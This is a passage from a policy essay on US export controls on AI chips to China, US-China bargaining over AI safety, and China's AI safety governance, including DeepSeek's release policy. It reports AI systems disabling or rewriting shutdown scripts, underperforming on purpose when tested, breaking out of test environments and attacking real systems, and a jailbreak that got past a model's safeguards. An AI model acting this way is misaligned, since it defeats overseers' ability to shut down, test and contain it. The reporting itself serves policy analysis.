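On 7 October 2022, the United States began restricting sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Buyers could get around the limit on each chip's power by combining many smaller chips, so a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, added a limit on computing power per unit of chip area. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the bureau also extended the controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad and would normally refuse licences for China.

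The bureau's main concern in 2023 was to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). In December 2024 it added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist and tightened the limits on chipmaking tools, partly to slow China's production of chips for advanced weapons, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*.

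In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms for 18 close partners, and restricted exports of the most advanced models' trained parameters. The Trump administration said in May it would not enforce the rule. It also warned that anyone using advanced Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, risked violating American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to limit the market for Chinese chips as well as the supply of American ones.

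### Selling the H200

The Trump administration then loosened one of the main controls. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, in return for a 25 per cent share for the US government. In January 2026 the bureau replaced its presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or weaker chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets several conditions:

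- The exporter may ship China no more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales must not delay any American order.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must check that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

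These conditions protect American supply and keep chips from prohibited users. None of them requires the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or to report accidents. Washington refused in 2024 to trade chip controls for Chinese commitments on safety, then eased one control in 2026 without asking for such commitments.

Under the January rule, a Chinese company could get a case-by-case review for H200s shipped to Shanghai, but the bureau would still refuse by default to license the same chips for that company's own data centre in Malaysia.

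### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent time on one. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in January 2025, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, was a leading customer of Oracle and other American cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese firms. The Korea Times reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Commerce Department put off replacing Biden's rule.

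Under the rule of 16 November, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Frontier developers train on many thousands of chips, so the limit is low. Biden's rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

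The rule's limit applies to the combined total of connected data centres, so companies cannot avoid it by splitting work between them. Hiring a middleman does not avoid it either, because the rule also covers customers who train models for Chinese companies, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. If a data centre's operator will not identify its customers, its supplier has to assume that the rule applies. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence.

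| How a Chinese company gets computing power | What the American rules say |
|---|---|
| Buys H200s or weaker chips from the United States for use in China | Case-by-case licence, with conditions |
| Buys better American chips | The bureau presumes to refuse |
| Rents a large amount of power from a foreign data centre | Case-by-case licence for the supplier or operator |
| Rents power only to recommend products or posts | Exempt, if the supplier reports it |
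| Makes its own chips | Limits on chipmaking tools and on foreign factories |

Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the bureau will consider each application on its merits, so the rule is less than a ban, and its effect depends on how many applications the bureau approves. The exemption for recommendation systems covers much of the business of online shops and social media companies. But the same chips can train a language model, so the exemption depends on honest reports of how they are used.

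The new rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau used to say that renting out computing power was a service outside its control, and had asked Congress for the authority to regulate it. The House passed a bill granting that authority in January 2026, but the bill has not become law, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule.

### China's reply

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it suppressed China's high-tech industries, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It made a similar complaint in June, when the United States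 moved to close other gaps in the controls.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Xi kept the meeting, and he met Trump at the airport and embraced him. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who thinks Beijing saw divisions in Washington behind the new curbs and hoped Trump would block further ones. Bessent and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, sat beside Trump during the talks. Both men's agencies had helped draft the rule.

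China also has leverage. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was to expire in late November. Beijing could also bring back its limits on rare earths, though García-Herrero expects this would destroy the trade truce.

The politics behind the rule make it hard for Beijing to interpret. A few days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive of Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting chips to China. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, wrote on X that this controversy had driven the rule. Chen Hong of East China Normal University similarly cited domestic pressure and power struggles between departments in comments to Global Times. If they are right, Chinese officials have little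 reason to think that a concession on AI safety would have prevented the rule.

### Distillation

Chip controls do not stop a Chinese developer from distilling American models, that is, training its own model on their answers. The developer still needs chips for the training, but distillation saves much of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like. American companies also distill their own models into smaller ones, and the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

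In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. McGuire describes "distillation attacks" and chip smuggling as parts of an aggressive campaign by Beijing to steal American technology. His essay offers no evidence that the Chinese government directed the companies. In September US agencies said only that the government probably knew, an accusation Beijing rejects. A developer can tell from its logs that many accounts asked coordinated questions, but it cannot easily tell how much a rival's model improved as a result or who gave the order.

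This uncertainty affects estimates of China's position. A company that relies on copying can stay close behind a leader but would struggle to overtake it, because it needs a better model to copy from. If distillation explains much of China's recent progress, American companies could widen their lead by detecting fake accounts more quickly. Faster detection would achieve little if that progress comes mainly from good engineering.

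Distillation is also a safety problem because a developer can copy a model's abilities without the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. But Washington raises it mainly as theft, which makes it hard to discuss in talks on shared risks.

### How far behind is China?

McGuire put China eight months behind the United States in the spring of 2026. He does not say how he arrived at that figure, but it is slightly higher than two independent estimates. The 80,000 Hours figure is about six and a half months. Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months.

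All of these estimates could understate the American lead. They depend on models that outsiders can test, and American developers sometimes hold back their best ones, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Chinese developers may also train with well-known tests in mind, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are in ordinary use.

The difference in ability that a gap in months represents also depends on how fast the field is moving. McGuire writes that the leading models double in capability every four months. On that assumption, a gap of eight months means two doublings, or a factor of four, while six and a half months means a factor of about three. He thinks much tighter export controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months, which would make American models about 23 or 64 times as capable as Chinese ones. These figures depend on the assumed doubling rate, and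 McGuire does not say which capability he is measuring, but they show why he calls such a lead "an eternity".

He also estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. That figure excludes the chips Chinese companies have bought, rented or smuggled, which may explain why the lag is only eight months. This is a good argument for McGuire's view that the loopholes matter. The licensed H200s could outweigh China's own production, because that production is so small and the January rule lets exporters ship China up to half as many H200s as American customers have received.

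A short gap between American and Chinese models gives Washington its own reason to talk. If Chinese models trail by six and a half to eight months, they would reach the level of hacking skill Mythos had in April sometime between late October and December 2026. Restricting an American model allows time to repair software, but only until a Chinese company publishes a similar one.

### Which fears the two countries share

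Siddiqui and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on whether the two countries worry about the same dangers. They used 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The government texts came from a policy database and a report by Concordia AI, and the rest were company white papers and model reports. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

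The researchers read the documents line by line and labeled 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, by the risk or policy each discussed. Two of them then separately rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They did not formally measure how consistently they had labeled the passages, so another team might have reached somewhat different results.

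The overlap was strong on only two risks, both fairly ordinary: that systems will be unreliable, and that users will be unable to find out how a system treats them. On the dangers that matter most for arms control, the two countries often worry about the same thing in different ways.

| Danger | In the American documents | In the Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Frequent concern about how much AI adds to what a weapon-maker could already find online | Less frequent, and usually as a type of forbidden content |
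| Hacking | Concern about autonomous attacks and about helping adversaries | Concern that AI could write malware |
| Theft of models | Developers should report how they protect their models | Companies and a standards body want protection against leaks |
| Loss of control | Much discussion | Some discussion |
| Mass persuasion | Concern mainly in company documents | Little direct discussion, though China regulates algorithms that can mobilise the public |

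A test by a Chinese state-linked institute placed hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography, so a model would pass by refusing to discuss them. An American evaluator would also ask whether the model could help a determined person make a chemical weapon more than a search engine could. A 2024 draft of a Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference.

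The American and Chinese texts agreed less on policy than on risk. They overlapped strongly on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies and experts, but weakly on risk assessments, disclosure and liability. The American sample is now out of date, because 161 of its 189 passages came from the executive branch and the administration has since changed.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss tests for dangerous abilities and ways to keep models from terrorists and criminals. Their evidence supports discussing both, but it cannot show what either government would give up to reduce a danger it recognises, which is the question the dispute over chips raises.

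### What each side would lose

Washington fears losing its lead in AI. McGuire argues that a smaller lead would let China threaten the United States with AI-enabled cyberattacks and military operations, and would give Chinese companies more of the profits from AI. He thinks such attacks by China may soon be the greatest threat to American national security. On this view, a safety agreement that helped China catch up could make the United States less safe even if both sides complied.

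Beijing fears that safety rules would make its lag permanent, and it objects to equal nuclear limits for the same reason. American officials have given it grounds for suspicion. In the January rule, the bureau cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" and says the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

Both governments may therefore want to prevent the same disaster but disagree about a deal that would make it less likely. An example with invented numbers shows how.

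Suppose two countries, a leader and a follower, each face a 5 per cent chance of an AI disaster in which each would lose 100. A pact that freezes both at their present level would cut the chance to 2 per cent. Each country's expected loss would fall from 5 to 2, a gain of 3.

But the follower has a 20 per cent chance of catching up, which would be worth 20. Signing would mean giving up 20 per cent of 20, or 4, to gain 3, so it refuses. The leader has a 10 per cent chance of pulling far ahead, also worth 20, so it would give up only 2 and would sign.

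Now suppose the leader tightens its chip controls and halves the follower's chance of catching up. The follower would then give up only 2 by signing, so it would accept. But the same controls may raise the leader's chance of pulling far ahead from 10 to 20 per cent. The leader would then give up 4 by signing and gain only 3, so it would refuse.

| Situation | Follower's gain minus loss | Leader's gain minus loss | Result |
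|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 2 = +1 | Follower refuses |
| Pressure lowers only the follower's chances | 3 − 2 = +1 | 3 − 2 = +1 | Both sign |
| Pressure also raises the leader's chances | 3 − 2 = +1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | Leader refuses |

In the first row, the follower refuses even though both countries consider the disaster equally bad. Americans who infer from China's complaints about chips that Beijing does not care about AI risk may therefore be wrong.

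### Maximum pressure and narrow talks

McGuire wants Washington to close every loophole in the export controls while holding talks only on safety. He expects China to refuse serious limits as long as it thinks it can catch up, as the follower does in the first row. He thinks that once China is far behind and afraid of American AI, it would accept limits and keep to them, because superior American models would help detect cheating. He does not explain how the models would do this, and elsewhere in the essay he says no agreement could be verified under present conditions.

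McGuire's plan depends on reaching the second row without continuing to the third, but a lead of 18 or 24 months would tempt an American president to keep going. He says that China might welcome even "modest constraints" on American AI, but he does not explain why Washington would accept them after gaining that lead. Washington could bind itself in advance, for example by publishing the limits it would accept once China signed, but the November rule does not do this.

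Pressure could also lead both countries to build faster and test less, which might raise the chance of disaster without a pact from 5 to 7 per cent. The pact would then be worth 5 to each side, and both would sign even in the third row. But if the talks failed, both would face the higher risk.

A pact also restrains the other side, a benefit that McGuire considers important but the example leaves out. If the follower would lose 20 from the leader's escape, preventing a 10 per cent chance of it is worth 2. Adding that to the first row turns the follower's loss of 1 into a gain of 1, so it would sign without pressure, but only if it believed the leader would keep the pact. A credible limit on American companies might therefore achieve part of what McGuire expects from chip controls.

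The November rule is a small test of his approach, since it closes one of the loopholes he names. China kept talking, which is evidence against the fear that pressure would end the dialogue at once. But China offered no new limits, and the pressure was not at its maximum because H200 sales were still possible.

### Keeping safety apart from trade

A second group, including Kimmel, would keep safety talks separate from disputes over trade and chips. This has a Cold War precedent. Siddiqui and colleagues recall that Washington and Moscow worked together to prevent unintended nuclear detonations while competing in almost everything else.

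Keeping safety talks separate from chip controls works for measures that weaken neither side's position. If an incident channel cut the chance of disaster from 5 to 4 per cent, each country would benefit and give up nothing, so there would be no need to discuss chips. The same may be true of exchanging methods for testing models, as long as the tests do not reveal how to build a better model.

Discussing chip export controls in a separate meeting works much less well for limits on what companies may train. In the example, the follower refuses because of what it would lose under the pact itself, and a separate meeting on chips would not change that loss.

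In practice, Washington has not kept the two subjects apart. In September 2025 it extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended that rule for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The United States justifies export controls on national security grounds, so Chinese officials could fairly ask why it will trade them for commercial concessions but not for safety ones. McGuire's narrow agenda has a similar weakness, because China would have to discuss safety without mentioning chips while Washington tightened its controls on them between meetings.

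### Putting chips on the table

China wants its complaints about restrictions to be part of the discussion. In the example, the leader could compensate the follower for signing. But the leader gains only 1 from the original pact, and the follower needs at least 1 to avoid a loss. If the leader loses exactly what the follower gains from a concession, any deal both would accept leaves neither better off than without a pact. For both to gain, the leader has to offer something the follower values more than the leader does. If easing a control gave the follower 2 and took 0.5 from the leader, the follower would gain 1 overall and the leader 0.5.

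Licences for older chips might meet that description, especially for hospitals or factories that run existing models. But China could put the chips to other uses, and McGuire warns that Washington would be giving China the means to catch up while hoping that it kept its word. Washington could not take the chips back if Beijing later broke the agreement.

Rented computing power would carry less of that risk, because a data centre can cut off a customer. The November rule already requires licences for large rentals to Chinese companies, so Washington could in principle approve some of them on condition that the customer tests its models and reports serious accidents. It could then withdraw the licence if the customer stopped doing so. Chinese companies might dislike depending on a licence that Washington could cancel at any time, but they have been renting from the same data centres without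 one.

Combining the subjects in a single negotiation could also let easier issues, such as soybean sales, keep pushing AI safety down the agenda. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides may want to start with something easy.

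Trump also could not easily guarantee what he offered. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China. Democrats won control of Congress in November and are promising to press for stricter controls when it meets in January. A Chinese negotiator who accepted a limit on training in return for chips would risk Congress stopping the chips while Beijing was still expected to keep the limit.

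## How China handles the gravest AI risks at home

If China accepted a limit on AI in talks with Washington, its agencies would have to enforce it on Chinese companies. Those agencies have often used their powers to regulate what chatbots may tell the public. They have much less practice dealing with models that could help someone make a pathogen or that resist being switched off, and most of what they have published on those dangers is advice.

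### Rules, standards and pledges

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the strongest powers over civilian AI. Since August 2023, a company has needed a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could sway opinion, and the CAC can have the service suspended. Companies held back their chatbots for months that year while the CAC finished the rules, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But the rules do not cover a model that a company trains and does not offer to the public, however dangerous it is.

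TC260, the standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance. It cannot punish anyone, but officials use some of its standards to judge whether a chatbot is ready for release. Companies help write the standards, and CSET's translation of one standard for generative AI lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud among the drafters.

The China AI Safety and Development Association has the least power of the three. Chinese institutions launched it in February 2025 as their counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It brings together existing universities and research bodies and has no authority to inspect companies. That July, it hosted the first full session on AI safety at Shanghai's annual AI conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety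 Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expected China's new global AI organisation to replace it as the main body for safety policy.

| Measure | Legal force | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot rules, 2023 | Binding | Security assessment before public launch, chiefly of content |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Government policy | Ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper actions |
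| Safety standard for AI agents | Mandatory once finished | Still in drafting |
| Export controls on AI, October 2026 | Draft, but registration is already compulsory | Licences for some technologies, a ban on others |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Guidance | Voluntary safeguards |
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | Company pledge | Testing and openness, with no penalty |

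None of China's binding measures appears to require developers to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. China revised its Cybersecurity Law to cover AI, but according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the revision created no new binding duties for developers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce such risks. California makes the largest developers publish their plans for doing so, but the United States has no federal equivalent.

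### How the official warnings changed

TC260 has published three editions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, and has gone from treating loss of control as a remote possibility to describing it in existing models. It wrote in the first edition, in September 2024, that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. It added in the second, a year later, that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before doing these things, according to The Standard. The second edition also covered the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and introduced a way of grading risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

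TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, is much more concrete. TC260 warns that models may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately underperformed when they recognised a test, or broke out of an isolated environment into real systems to improve their scores. The preface contains the warning about self-improving AI that might escape human control.

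An appendix covers how companies should supervise AI agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* ("China's chilling warning about AI risk") compares the approach to managing staff. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a human signs off on high-risk actions, and the company withdraws an agent's credentials when retiring it. These are sensible precautions against an agent that exceeds its instructions, but they would do less to limit the risks of using AI to build better AI, which Chinese companies remain free to do.

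TC260 also calls promoting innovation the first priority of AI governance, and its framework lists foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks because they could cut off the supply of chips and software. A Chinese official who complains about American chip controls in a meeting on AI safety is therefore following the framework.

Other official bodies treat the gravest dangers as less urgent. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia also notes that the government's arms control white paper mentioned combining AI with dual-use chemicals but not other ways AI could help with such weapons. TC260's plans for agent standards focus on data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between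 systems, though they also include ways for people to intervene, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

The think tank published its ranking before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. The same month, Concordia reported that the regulator had also flagged the risks of combining AI with biology. Chinese officials seem to have grown more worried within a year, and they had American accidents to learn from as well as their own research.

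### What Chinese developers publish

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found these commitments very similar to the pledges Western developers had made in Seoul that May. Both groups promised to look for severe dangers through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They also promised to be open about what their models can do and to set up security teams. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai), had signed in Seoul.

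Outsiders have had little chance to check whether the companies kept these promises. DeepSeek tested its models internally for the gravest risks, according to an unnamed source in South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* (2025), but Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce such results. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that when the company released its V3.2 model three months later, the documentation mentioned no safety tests before release. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only about 31 of them (3.6 per cent), according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Many of the 857 were probably small models or variants with little potential for harm, so the share is weaker evidence about the most capable ones.

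For the December 2025 AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, a panel of experts graded eight Chinese and Western companies. The panel graded them on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling AI that surpasses people, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Of the Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba a D−. The American companies Meta and xAI also received a D. No company scored above a D on controlling superhuman AI.

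Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what a company discloses, using 100 yes-or-no items. DeepSeek met about a third of them and Alibaba about a quarter, which put both within the Western range, though towards the bottom of it. Anthropic met just under half, while Mistral, the leading French developer, met fewer than a fifth. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek no credit for explaining how it acquires its training data.

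Both indexes depend heavily on published information, so a company that tests carefully but publishes little will score badly. Direct tests of the models avoid that problem. When the US Commerce Department's testing centre used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) in September 2025, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The same department runs the chip controls against China, but *Security Stress Test*, an independent study by Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), reached a similar conclusion about a later model. It found DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards weak against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, among others.

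Concordia AI runs its own monitoring platform for frontier models. Early in 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August it reported that its risk measures had risen severalfold. Both findings appear in the headlines of its *AI Safety in China*.

### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on what it would check before releasing a model. About a week earlier, Concordia had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's guardrails, and in 12 per cent with them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports both the policy and the tests.

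The policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, manipulation of people, and loss of control. DeepSeek compares each new model with its rivals on each danger separately, because a model with a mediocre overall score may still be unusually good at hacking.

| How the model compares on a given danger | When DeepSeek may publish its weights |
|---|---|
| L1: weaker than the best open-weight model | Under the normal procedure |
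| L2: matches the best open-weight model but not the leading closed ones | After steps to reduce the risk, a test without guardrails and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3: matches or beats the leading closed models | Only if DeepSeek documents a safety margin below its red lines, again with the committee's approval |

DeepSeek's test without guardrails matters because people who download the model's weights (its trained parameters) do not get the filters on DeepSeek's website. But they can also retrain the model to remove its built-in refusals. OpenAI tried to anticipate this in 2025 by retraining its own open-weight model to be as dangerous as OpenAI could make it before deciding to release it. DeepSeek's test would be more informative if it included this kind of retraining.

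The levels also depend on what competitors have released. If a rival publishes a model that is good at hacking banks, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would count as L1 and need no special review. One could defend this, since criminals would already have the rival's model. But if each company may publish up to the level of the last release, the models that anyone can download will become more dangerous step by step. The red lines are supposed to stop that, but they have no numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its analysis of how close a model came to them.

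Even so, the policy is a change of position. In July DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that even its strongest models would be open, according to AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* ("Has DeepSeek changed its mind about being open?"), which relied on Russian retellings of his remarks. DeepSeek has now given itself grounds to break that promise. It has not yet named a model it will withhold, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) ("Chinese AI may block downloads of its most advanced technologies") notes.

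### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the hardest test of Beijing's priorities because a mistake in releasing one cannot be undone. TC260 acknowledges in Framework 3.0 that users may remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot fix every copy. It also criticises closed models for having rules that outsiders struggle to audit.

China has strong economic reasons to keep publishing its models' weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says open weights have won Chinese companies trust and users around the world, at some cost in revenue. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives examples from countries that compete with China: Japan's Rakuten built a model on DeepSeek's V3, partly with government money, and Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen. Beijing also gains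 influence when other countries depend on Chinese models, which it would lose if the best ones stayed closed.

Openness has safety benefits as well. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model to investigate the July attack because more restricted American models were less useful for the task. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models in general, according to AI Safety in China. Her warning is partly aimed at the US government, which has considered limiting American companies' use of Chinese models.

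In a speech in Shanghai in July, Xi urged countries to encourage open source, then asked them to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a familiar Chinese formula in which the state insists on both development and security even where they conflict. He concluded in August that Beijing had yet to decide how to balance the two.

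By then officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, which would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The proposed bans would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds for large models: training that takes 10²⁶ calculations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten. The Biden administration used the same number of calculations in 2023 to decide which models American companies had to report.

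Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and other online services. That makes some sense for safety, because a company can watch for misuse of a service it runs. It would also suit a government that wanted to sell access to its best technology without giving the technology away. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks hacking in Asia, thinks Beijing increasingly regards the hacking abilities of Chinese models as strategic assets (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Bloomberg).

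It is unclear how the draft would treat a model that a company posts online for everyone. Exporters already have to register when they license a listed technology abroad, and an open licence might count. Concordia thought the controls would not end open-weight releases. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, similarly thinks Beijing is showing that it could stop them if it wanted to.

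Companies have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that by mid-November, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model.

Alibaba's decision comes closest to a case of a Chinese model being held back for safety, but the evidence that safety was the reason is weak. Alibaba had kept some of its best models closed before, probably to earn money from them, and it may also have been preparing for the export rules. Anthropic gave a clearer safety reason when it restricted Mythos. There is no public record of the Chinese government stopping a particular model because it might help someone build a weapon or might escape human control.

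### Judging words by enforcement

MIRI presents its 13-entry compilation of promising Chinese statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. The first entry is Xi's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In another, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compares reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. China's UN ambassador told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments.

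Such statements are easy to make without acting on them, and none of the 13 entries describes a penalty or a model that a regulator stopped. Several quote scholars, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who do not speak for the government. MIRI wants an international agreement and looked for signs that China would join one, so the list leaves out statements that point the other way, such as TC260's ranking of innovation as the first priority. China Media Project adds that the Party's aim of using AI to build national strength severely limits what individual Chinese scientists and companies can do, whatever they believe about the danger.

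Tse, in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, argues that American companies and officials use the belief that China does not care about AI safety as an excuse for their own haste. Tse heads Concordia AI, which works with Chinese developers and has an interest in their reputation, but he is right that the belief is too simple. Leaders' words can matter in China because officials turn them into instructions. In the July speech, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Two months later, TC260 included the same list, almost word for word, in the principles of Framework 3.0.

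Principles in a voluntary framework are not backed by fines. The CAC can enforce rules on a large scale. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products for offences such as cloning people's faces and voices without consent or operating without registration. It has no comparable record on weapons or loss of control. This may be partly because few Chinese models were capable enough to need such enforcement until recently, but that explanation is becoming less convincing now that the companies themselves are removing hacking abilities.

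American enforcement is not much stronger. Each government's toughest step on frontier models concerns foreigners. Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, and Beijing proposed its export controls in October. Neither measure would stop a company from training a dangerous model for use at home. China's planned standard for AI agents could go further, because it would be mandatory. If the drafters require companies to be able to stop their agents reliably, the CAC could act against those that can't, provided it treats a breach as seriously as it treats forbidden content.

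## The argument in China over comparing AI with nuclear weapons

Chinese agencies are unlikely to enforce strict limits on frontier models unless their leaders think the limits serve China. Chinese scholars disagree about whether they do. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) make the most detailed case against borrowing from nuclear arms control, in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"). Both teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and their article appeared in a journal published by Peking University.

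### The trap of the nuclear analogy

Su and Jia object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, an idea that has spread from scientists to diplomats. Yoshua Bengio has compared advanced AI to nuclear technology and wants governments to control it similarly. Kissinger and Allison hoped that Washington and Beijing could learn from nuclear arms control how to prevent an AI arms race. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Security Council for an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Su and Jia write that Guterres borrowed from Kissinger and Allison, but he made his appeal in July 2023, three months before Kissinger and Allison's essay came out.

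The two scholars accept that AI and nuclear technology both have civilian and military uses, could cause a catastrophe, and advanced quickly while great powers were competing. But they deny that these similarities show how to control AI.

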